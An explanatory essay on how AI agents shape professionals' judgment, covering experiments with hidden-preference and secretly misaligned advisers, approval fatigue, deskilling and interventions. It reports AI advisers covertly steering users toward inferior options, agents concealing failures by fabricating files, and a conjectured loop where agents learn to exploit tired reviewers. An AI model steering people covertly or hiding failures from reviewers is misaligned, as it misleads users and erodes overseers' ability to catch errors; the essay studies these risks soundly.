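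The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. A group of 50 is too small to rule out a moderate benefit from experience. Still, the contrast with the mammography experiment makes sense, because a very experienced radiologist can sometimes recognise that a suggested rating is wrong, whereas yield per hectare isn't wrong, so expertise in statistics doesn't help someone spot an error.

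The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation. Its preference shifted that choice by 17 points (p = 0.069). If the preference had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear in about 7% of such trials. A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 35 points, so the trial is compatible with no direct effect and with quite a large one. Herdagdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent led people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. That effect was 23 points and also not statistically significant (p = 0.110).

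The agent could still affect the recommendation through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the preferences that the coin had assigned on the four analytical choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This is to be expected if the participants did their jobs properly, because the board had set a threshold that left analysts much less to decide once they had an estimate. An adviser who scrutinizes only the agent's final recommendation could therefore miss its influence on the earlier choices.

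### What the analysts said afterwards

Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Nobody guessed that the agent's preferences had been assigned, and participants who followed the agent every time were as confident as everyone else. When explaining their choices, 77% of participants repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers.

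The 77% figure is hard to interpret on its own because there are only a few standard reasons for preferring yield per hectare, and an analyst who had never used the agent might well have given one of them. Near-verbatim repetition is better evidence that the words came from the agent. People also normally justify a choice by giving reasons, without saying where they heard them. If the client asks why her projection ends at 90, the adviser will talk about life expectancy, and it isn't dishonest of him to leave out the software.

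Even so, these explanations would mislead anyone who used them to check for independent judgment. A manager reading the analysts' reports would have seen sensible reasons presented as the analyst's own and, in most cases, no mention of the agent. Professionals may not be able to identify the agent's influence even if asked. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents who averaged seven to nine years of experience valued properties from listings with manipulated prices. The listed prices swayed their valuations as much as they swayed those of undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their professional judgment.

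### How far the result applies

The 86% figure comes from one task with synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. An adviser who has arranged pensions for 20 years probably has firmer views about where a projection should end. No real farm depended on the outcome. In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) calls the task fairly low-stakes and value-neutral. Although the trial didn't test this, she suspects that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them, and that the effect also depends on how well the agent's preference fits their own biases.

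The hidden instructions also made the agent more one-sided than usual. An ordinary agent might mention both options, or choose one without arguing for it. The trial tested a persistent advocate, so an agent in everyday use could have a smaller effect.

Herdagdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan before collecting data prevents researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The delay hardly threatens the main finding, because no reasonable change of method would eliminate a 72-point gap. It matters more for the 17-point result on the recommendation, which a slightly different analysis might have moved across the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

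Eleven people did the analysis without the agent. IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The groups weren't randomly assigned, so they may have differed in skill or effort, and 55% of 11 is only six people. But the difference is large, and the agent probably accounts for at least some of it.

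A firm that counted only flaws would conclude from these figures that the agent had improved its analysts' work, and it would probably be right. But the same analysts let a coin flip decide most of their judgment calls. A firm that wants its professionals to exercise judgment as well as catch errors has to measure the two separately.

### Persuaded or going along

The analysts may have followed the agent because it gave them good arguments. Both options were defensible, so there was a good case for whichever one the coin flip selected, and a reasonable person who hears one good case and no reply will often accept it. If so, the analysts used their judgment but had arguments for only one option. Many of them repeated the agent's arguments, which fits this explanation.

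They may instead have deferred, taking the agent's option because it was already there and seemed competent. The 39% of choices in which people neither took a position nor asked about alternatives fit this explanation better. Someone who defers can still repeat an argument afterwards when filling in a questionnaire. Herdagdelen and colleagues don't settle the question, and both could easily have happened to the same person on different choices.

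Further experiments could separate persuasion from deference. If the agent named its preferred option without giving reasons, people who needed persuading should follow it less, while people who were deferring should follow it about as often. Having the agent give plainly weak reasons would be a similar test. Researchers could also have the agent present the best case for each option and then state a preference. If participants still chose the preferred option 86% of the time, one-sided argument could hardly explain it.

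Another test would come after the choice. Suppose an analyst chooses yield per hectare because the agent said the farms' cost records were unreliable, and then learns that an auditor has verified the records. She should reconsider without a prompt from the agent if its argument persuaded her, but the news would mean little to her if she had only gone along with the agent.

What a firm should do depends on whether the agent persuades an adviser or the adviser defers to it. A persuaded adviser needs to hear the other side. One who defers may skim both cases and choose whichever option the agent recommends, so it would help more to ask for his view before he sees the recommendation.

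Deferring can also be sensible. In an essay abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency*, 2026), the law professor Thomas Smith argues that it is often rational to defer to a machine whose advice is reliably better than one's own. In the trial, a coin flip determined the agent's preference, so it contained no information about which option was better. The participants couldn't have known this, and an ordinary agent's preference may well reflect something useful about the data. This defence of deferring is weaker when the choice depends on values. An agent may know more than the adviser about life expectancy without knowing how much the client would mind running out of money at 91.

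### Advisers with a hidden goal

The agent in the Anthropic trial had a side but no reason to harm anyone. In an experiment published in *PNAS* in September 2026, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues gave AI advisers a goal that conflicted with the user's interests. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the researchers presented 233 people with everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work. Each decision had four options, one of them designed to be best. Participants rated the options, talked to an adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

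One adviser was neutral. Another had secret instructions under which it earned 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular inferior option, 50 for any other inferior option and none for the best one. A third had the same goal and a set of established influence tactics. The two misaligned advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer an inferior option by roughly five to eight. On financial decisions the shift was as large as 38 percentage points, compared with 20 on emotional decisions.

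Most people still found the misaligned advisers helpful. In the financial scenarios, 87% found one helpful and 79% the other, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. In the emotional scenarios, 86.5% found one misaligned adviser helpful, compared with 87.2% for the neutral one. Some participants said unprompted that they had noticed a possible ulterior motive. Adding the influence tactics did not reliably increase the effect.

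These decisions had a best answer, so the *PNAS* experiment could measure over-reliance, which the Anthropic trial couldn't. The sizes of the two effects aren't comparable, because the *PNAS* participants rated options they had already considered, while the Anthropic participants made choices during a piece of work. The *PNAS* participants also weren't professionals at work. They made hypothetical choices about their own lives, with no client, file or licence at stake, and the advisers had the participants' personality profiles. A pension adviser has more reason to be suspicious of the advice and more knowledge to judge it.

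He would have a harder task, though, if his agent combined the hidden goal of one experiment with the honesty of the other. Suppose his firm earns a fee when clients transfer, and someone has configured the agent to favour projections that end at 90. In 1,000 files where 90 and 95 are equally defensible, advisers working alone might use 90 in 500. If the agent had as much influence as in the Anthropic trial, they would use it in 860. In the earlier table of 16 analyses, the money lasted in six of the eight cases where the projection ended at 90 and in two of the eight where it ended at 95. If the other settings are equally likely, the number of clients whose transfer looks affordable would rise from 500 to 680. Each letter would be accurate and defensible, and people would see the pattern only if they compared the files.

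### The same choice in 91% of runs

An agent can favour one side without hidden instructions. Herdagdelen and colleagues also ran the analysis with an unmodified agent. *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026), which relays an essay by the management scholar Nicolai Foss, reports that this agent chose the same combination of analytical approaches in 91% of 123 runs. Cornelißen gives the same percentage but says it covers all five choices, including the recommendation.

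Agents can create false consensus, in which several people seem to have reached the same conclusion independently but took it from one source. Suppose three analysts make the four analytical choices. If they worked independently and were equally likely to pick either option each time, all three would choose the same combination about once in 256 times. If each accepted whatever an unmodified agent produced, all three would match about three times in four (0.91³). A board would find three matching reports more convincing than one, but most of the agreement would come from the agent.

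Statisticians can express the loss as a number of independent estimates. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and their errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, together they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Three estimates with unrelated errors are worth three. If the correlation is 0.8, they are worth only about 1.15, so the second and third add very little.

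A firm should want consistency, so that two clients in the same position get the same advice. The tool in Aon's pension test drew criticism for giving different recommendations on the same information. An agent might also keep choosing a method because most experts would choose it. To check this, researchers could have many analysts make the same judgment calls without AI. If 91% of them chose the agent's combination, its consistency would reflect a real consensus, but if they split evenly, it would conceal a disagreement that the board should know about.

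Foss concludes that organisations may need to distinguish several approvals from several independent evaluations. He says a reviewer who adopts the agent's assumptions before looking at the evidence "may provide little independent scrutiny", even if the review that follows is conscientious. This applies to the pension transfer, because a qualified specialist must give or check the advice. The client gets a second assessment if she makes her own projection from the scheme's documents, but if she puts the file through the agent that the adviser used, she will probably get the same end date and approve it.

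## Fatigue and loss of skill

Most of the experiments on over-reliance and judgment calls lasted an hour or two, but an adviser may review an agent's drafts all day for years. His attention can fade during the day, though it normally recovers by the next. His skills can also decline over months or years, because the agent now does the work that used to keep him in practice. These problems need different remedies, since rest won't restore a forgotten skill, such as valuing a pension, and a refresher course won't restore a tired adviser's attention.

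### Why rare errors are hard to catch

People are bad at watching for things that seldom happen. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on the people who supervise automated plants, cites studies of vigilance, or sustained attention. In these studies, even highly motivated people couldn't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a visual target. They missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

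Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found the same pattern among professionals. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the routine work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 in one session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

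Besides the difference in rarity, the radiologists knew that the second session was a study. But they had thought the patients in the first session were real, so they probably weren't trying less hard then. Evans and colleagues think that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need more convincing before they report one. This is usually sensible, but it works badly when the job is to find rare things.

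A better agent could therefore make each remaining error harder to catch. As an illustration, suppose the laboratory figures apply to an adviser's reviews. If 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and he misses 16% of those, 16 wrong letters go out. If a new model gets ten of the 1,000 drafts wrong and he misses 30% of those, three go out. His clients are much better off, but he now reads 1,000 drafts to catch seven errors instead of 84.

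Finding an error may restore a reviewer's attention only briefly. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. They fixed 12 of 24 when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and participants overall did no better after a visible failure than before one, so the evidence is only suggestive.

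### The fiftieth request

Coding agents are useful for studying approval fatigue, or fading attention to routine requests, because many of them ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. About 62% of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests disabled.

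Most of the commands are probably safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't paying attention. To test whether people would notice a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and didn't tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

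Only the fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, and some of that may be because the testers who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. More than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early on. These testers may have brought the habit from earlier work, or cared little about a project that wasn't theirs. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

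Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. A pension recommendation is more like a plan, because it arrives less often and the adviser has some idea of what it should contain. The 39% rate is encouraging, though it may partly reflect poor plans or users who changed their minds. However, an adviser who has to approve 60 routine letters before lunch is in much the same position as the testers.

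### Alerts in hospitals

Doctors face similar requests from prescribing software, which warns them when two drugs may interact. They must override the warning to go ahead. According to the review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, doctors in different health systems overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that after enough false warnings, overriding can become a habit, and clinicians miss the true ones too.

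But a high override rate can also mean that the alerts are poor. At one large hospital in the first review, the software averaged 48 alerts per admission, and 92% of them were clinically insignificant. A doctor who judged every alert correctly would have overridden 92% of them, more than the median doctor did elsewhere. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* also warns against equating overrides with fatigue, since a doctor may know of an exception or have already seen the same message.

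Studies that compare heavy and light exposure are more informative. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians paid less attention to each alert when a patient's visit triggered more of them. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses with more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses with fewer than ten. The nurses rated their own vigilance, and wards with more alerts may be busier in other ways. Still, both findings are consistent with Anthropic's test. The hospital with 48 alerts per admission eventually withdrew its system and brought back a version with 75% fewer alerts, which clinicians accepted more readily.

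### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants in which a computer runs the process and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Designers of such plants automate whatever they can and leave operators with the rest, which is mostly monitoring and emergencies. But people lose skills they don't practice, and automation removes the practice, so experienced operators who have only monitored for a long time may have lost the skill to run the process themselves. They usually have to step in when something out of the ordinary has happened, which takes more skill than running the plant on a normal day.

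Bainbridge also points out that a firm installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, then asks a person to check those decisions. That person can't check each one at the computer's speed and can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. Requiring a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Lisanne Bainbridge, in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), thought the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. The last irony she describes is that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

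A pension adviser has some advantages over a plant operator. He can usually take an hour over a doubtful draft, and reading drafts keeps him in touch with clients' cases. But Bainbridge argues that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and an adviser who approves a projection that ends too early may not find out for 25 years.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of lost skill among professionals using AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the system was on or off depending on the date of the examination.

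Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. When the doctors used AI, the rate was 25.3%, which was lower than their rate before AI was introduced, although this difference wasn't statistically significant.

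Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani said this heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits. The detection rate fell most in the two centres that started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

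Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, call the change "skill reallocation". If AI reliably spots growths, doctors may get less practice at spotting them and concentrate on examining the whole lining or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. This view is reasonable, but the study gives no evidence that the doctors improved at anything else. In the same exchange, Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as "hypothesis-generating". A year later, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* still found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in this study.

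### After the AI was switched off

A larger Norwegian trial did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. This time, the researchers measured how often doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

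| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had AI. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is consistent with a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, which would be almost as large as the Polish one.

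Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The loss of skill may therefore be temporary. This would fit Osmani's suggestion about habits, since a doctor used to the marks might search less carefully on a day without them, then recover once she knows they aren't coming back. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a firm that uses an agent for only some files.

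A Japanese-led group, Okumura and colleagues, also found no decline in unaided detection over three years of AI use. An editorial on their study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI. None of these studies separately measured how often doctors noticed a growth that the AI had missed, which is closer to what a reviewer has to do.

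### People who never learn the job

Bainbridge worried that later generations would never acquire the skill because they would never have done the work themselves. In the letters on the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov suggest that trainees who wait for the AI's marks may never learn to search the bowel systematically.

The little evidence from colonoscopy doesn't support this fear. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors were no worse after the AI was removed, although each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, and three did 25 or fewer in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI from the start with doctors who had trained conventionally. The AI-trained doctors later did better on quality measures, but the study included only six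 doctors.

Colonoscopy may also be an unusually favourable case for learning with AI. The AI marks something the trainee can immediately examine, and she still steers the camera and looks at everything else, so the marks may teach her what to look for. A junior adviser who receives a finished pension recommendation doesn't have to choose the assumptions or work out why they matter.

He may need that experience to review the agent's work. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The beginner group had only six people and the advanced group only seven. But if the pattern holds in other professions, a firm whose juniors only approve drafts could eventually run out of people who can tell when a draft is wrong. The firm may not notice for years, because its senior advisers learned the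 job before it started using agents.

### A loop between tired reviewers and agents

Mitchell and colleagues bring fatigue and lost skill together in the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a way in which the damage could spread from the reviewer to the agent:

1. People who rely on agents get less practice and tire of approving, so they review less well.
2. They start to judge drafts by quick signs such as fluent prose.
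3. Developers use people's approvals to train or evaluate the next version of the agent.
4. The new version produces confident summaries and oversimplified plans, because people approve these most easily.
5. Such drafts weaken the reviewers' judgment further.

This could happen without anyone intending it whenever developers measure approval but want well-checked work. For example, an adviser who approves short letters faster than long ones might teach an agent to leave out the paragraph on what the client gives up.

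The evidence for the first step is fairly good on attention and mixed on skill. The second step also has some support. The dermatologists who used CORA were more likely to adopt a wrong answer when a source seemed to back it. On the third step, developers commonly train language models on human feedback, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show that this feedback has included professionals' approvals of agents' drafts. They add that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models. They see this as weakening a human corrective, but it would also reduce the influence of approvals from tired professionals.

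The fourth step is conjecture, though related research makes it plausible. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that users prefer more flattering models, but nobody has yet shown that an agent became easier to approve because its reviewers were tired. The fifth step depends on the fourth, and Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". They suggest one way to test it, which is to track whether an agent's style changes as its users show more signs of fatigue.

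An agent could also learn which failures its reviewer is unlikely to inspect. Researchers have already found agents that concealed failures, for example by fabricating files, but this isn't evidence that agents time their concealment to when the reviewer is tired.

The slogan is a little misleading because much of the research behind it concerns people who let AI do their work, whether or not they also oversee it. An adviser who prepares half his files himself and reviews the agent's drafts for the rest is also overseeing the agent, but he stays in practice.

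### Whether people will adapt

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are modest and temporary. People learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, so they may also learn to work with agents, and a firm that redesigns its work now could be doing so for problems that won't last.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often while keeping track of a long plan. They say a growing number of people report trouble staying engaged, and they cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up, and that better reasoning can worsen some failures, such as inventing tools that don't exist.

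The first reply is weaker for an adviser who reads a finished draft at his own pace, which is much like evaluating a document. The self-reports and brain recordings show a current effect but can't show that it will last. The speed at which models change is a better argument, because an adviser who has learned one model's weaknesses may have to start again with the next.

People also need feedback to adapt, and someone who follows a bad search result to a closed restaurant gets it much sooner than a pension adviser does. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who often delegated work to agents were no better at catching hidden defects than those who seldom did. But participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice with the tasks may explain part of that improvement, but participants'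 confidence did not become a better guide to whether they had caught the defect.

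## Ways to help reviewers judge for themselves

A rested adviser who has kept up his skills may still accept a fluent draft without forming a view of his own. His firm can make this less likely by changing when he sees the agent's answer, what comes with it, or how the firm checks his work. Most of these measures take time, and researchers have tested some much better than others.

### Answering first

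Medicine and aviation use checklists and pauses to interrupt quick judgments, a technique called cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice. In the study, 199 people saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of them wrong. Some people saw each suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing it.

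When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who were immediately shown it chose the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% with the three forcing designs and 49% with no AI. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, and all three worked about equally well. But they didn't make people more accurate across all the meals, probably because people also made less use of the good suggestions.

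People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. They found the forcing designs more complex, and the more they liked or trusted a system, the worse they did when its suggestions were wrong. A firm that chose its software by asking advisers what they enjoy using could end up with the version that protects clients least. The forcing designs also mostly helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

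Choosing ingredients for $2.50 isn't much like professional work, but doctors have since tried answering before seeing advice from newer models. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult written cases to 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. Half worked alone. The others made a diagnosis, saw GPT-5's suggestion and could then revise. The right answer was among the assisted doctors' final three diagnoses in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors working alone.

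Only one of the doctors' 69 initially right answers became wrong after they saw a wrong suggestion from GPT-5. The 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so its mistakes may mislead doctors more often than one time in 69. The doctors were much worse at accepting right suggestions than at rejecting wrong ones. They corrected 85 of the 178 answers where they were initially wrong and GPT-5 was right.

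Doctors with AI were right in only 25.4% of their first answers, compared with 37.2% for doctors working alone. The doctors with AI were somewhat less experienced, but they may also have tried less hard because they knew a suggestion was coming. Having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's does little good if they just type something to get to the next screen.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who saw an AI's opinion before answering with doctors who saw it afterwards. Seventy American physicians worked through cases with a customised GPT-4. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85% on average, while those who answered first scored 75% unaided and 82% after seeing its opinion. The overall difference between the groups' final scores wasn't statistically significant, but the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about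 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

This result doesn't favour pre-commitment, though the AI was usually right in these cases. Committing to an answer first protects against wrong advice but can get in the way of good advice, so its value depends on how often the agent errs. It is also useful in judgment calls, where neither option is wrong. An adviser who writes "project to 95" before seeing the agent's 90, and then accepts it, at least knows that he changed his mind. He can write his answer while the agent is working, so this needn't cause a delay.

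### Explanations and stated confidence

An explanation can make a claim easier to check, or it can just make the claim more believable. Suppose a check takes *c* minutes, the reviewer thinks the claim is wrong with probability *p*, and a missed error would later cost him *L* minutes. Checking saves him time only if

$$c < pL$$

Suppose the draft states that the client's old pension rises with prices, and the adviser would lose two hours if this were wrong. If he thinks there is a 10% chance of a mistake, a check is worth up to 12 minutes of his time. A confident paragraph about the scheme may lower his estimate to 2%, and then even a three-minute check would seem to take more time than it saves. A link to the exact paragraph of the rules might cut the check to one minute, which is worthwhile at either estimate. The client could lose far more than two hours' work, so the firm shouldn't let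 the adviser decide whether to check based on his own convenience.

The research fits this account fairly well. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people seldom work through each explanation and instead treat its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. Lumbroso cites a study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's recommendations, right or wrong. In later work by Chen and colleagues, showing people how much each factor counted had the same effect, while showing them comparable examples improved their decisions. Kim and colleagues found that language models' explanations also made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency.

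A source helps only if the reviewer reads it critically, as shown by the dermatologists who saw support for CORA's wrong answers. People also defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Lumbroso recommends that an agent's report always list what the agent did not verify. This would give the adviser a short list of places to start checking, although the list could be incomplete.

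Showing reviewers an AI's step-by-step reasoning may help them more than showing only its answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Some of this advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. In cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference.

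Showing the AI's confidence has also had mixed results. Buçinca and colleagues showed some people a confidence percentage whenever their simulated AI was unsure, and it didn't significantly improve their decisions. The colour-coded ratings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* did help physicians, but they came with a figure for the model's general accuracy, so we can't tell from the trial which of the two mattered. A firm can easily calculate the general accuracy figure from its own corrected drafts.

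### Two cases instead of one

The analysts in Anthropic's trial mostly heard the argument for one side. An agent could instead present the strongest arguments for ending the client's projection at age 90 and at age 95, at equal length and without stating a preference. The adviser would then have to choose between them himself instead of approving the agent's choice.

The evidence for this is indirect, and some of it is discouraging. Spitzer and colleagues gave one group of radiologists GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses, ranked and briefly justified. Doctors often consider alternatives in this way to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. But when the top diagnosis was wrong, these radiologists still gave it as their answer 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for radiologists who were shown only one diagnosis and it was wrong. GPT-4 made different mistakes in the two formats,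 so some of the gap may reflect which cases it got wrong. Still, a ranked list recommends its top diagnosis, and the alternatives below may make that diagnosis look well considered.

The system that Everett and colleagues tested came closer to a debate. It was supposed to set out where its assessment and the doctor's agreed and differed, then criticise both assessments. The doctors who had answered first improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and worsened them in 12. Nobody tested the criticism separately from the AI's own answer, so it's unclear how much the criticism contributed.

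Reading two opposing cases takes about twice as long as reading one, and a capable agent can write a good case for a bad option. Presenting both sides evenly could also weaken the FCA's useful presumption against transfers. It would be better to use this format only for choices with two defensible answers, such as the end date, and to vary which case comes first.

### The professional decides and the AI checks

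NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who came to a Nairobi clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, who was treating him, thought he had a cold. Then a yellow box appeared on her screen with a message to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

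The box came from AI Consult, which reverses the usual roles. The clinician examines the patient, records findings and decides, while a language model checks for mistakes. In the first version, clinicians at Penda Health, which runs the clinics, had to press a button to get this check, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The next version ran automatically whenever a clinician finished part of the record. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell offered optional advice. Clinicians had to read a red pop-up before continuing, but they could still leave their decision unchanged.

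*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians at each clinic to see the alerts. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool then rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or roughly one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. They also seemed to learn from it. The share of their visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%, while their colleagues' share stayed about the same.

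The raters saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and helped write it. Patients whose clinicians had the tool were about as likely to report that they weren't feeling better (3.8%) as patients whose clinicians didn't (4.3%).

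A later trial's main measure was patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Experts again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better with AI Consult.

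Failures were rarer than expected, so the study could have missed a small benefit. The clinicians also left much of the advice unused. Experts rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% of them fully and 57.3% in part. The experts thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 72% of these cases. Having the AI check the professional's work, rather than the reverse, means the professional still has to think, but it also lets them ignore a correct warning.

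The timing of a warning affects whether people use it. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. An adviser would probably also find it awkward to reverse his advice if the warning arrived after he had told the client she could transfer.

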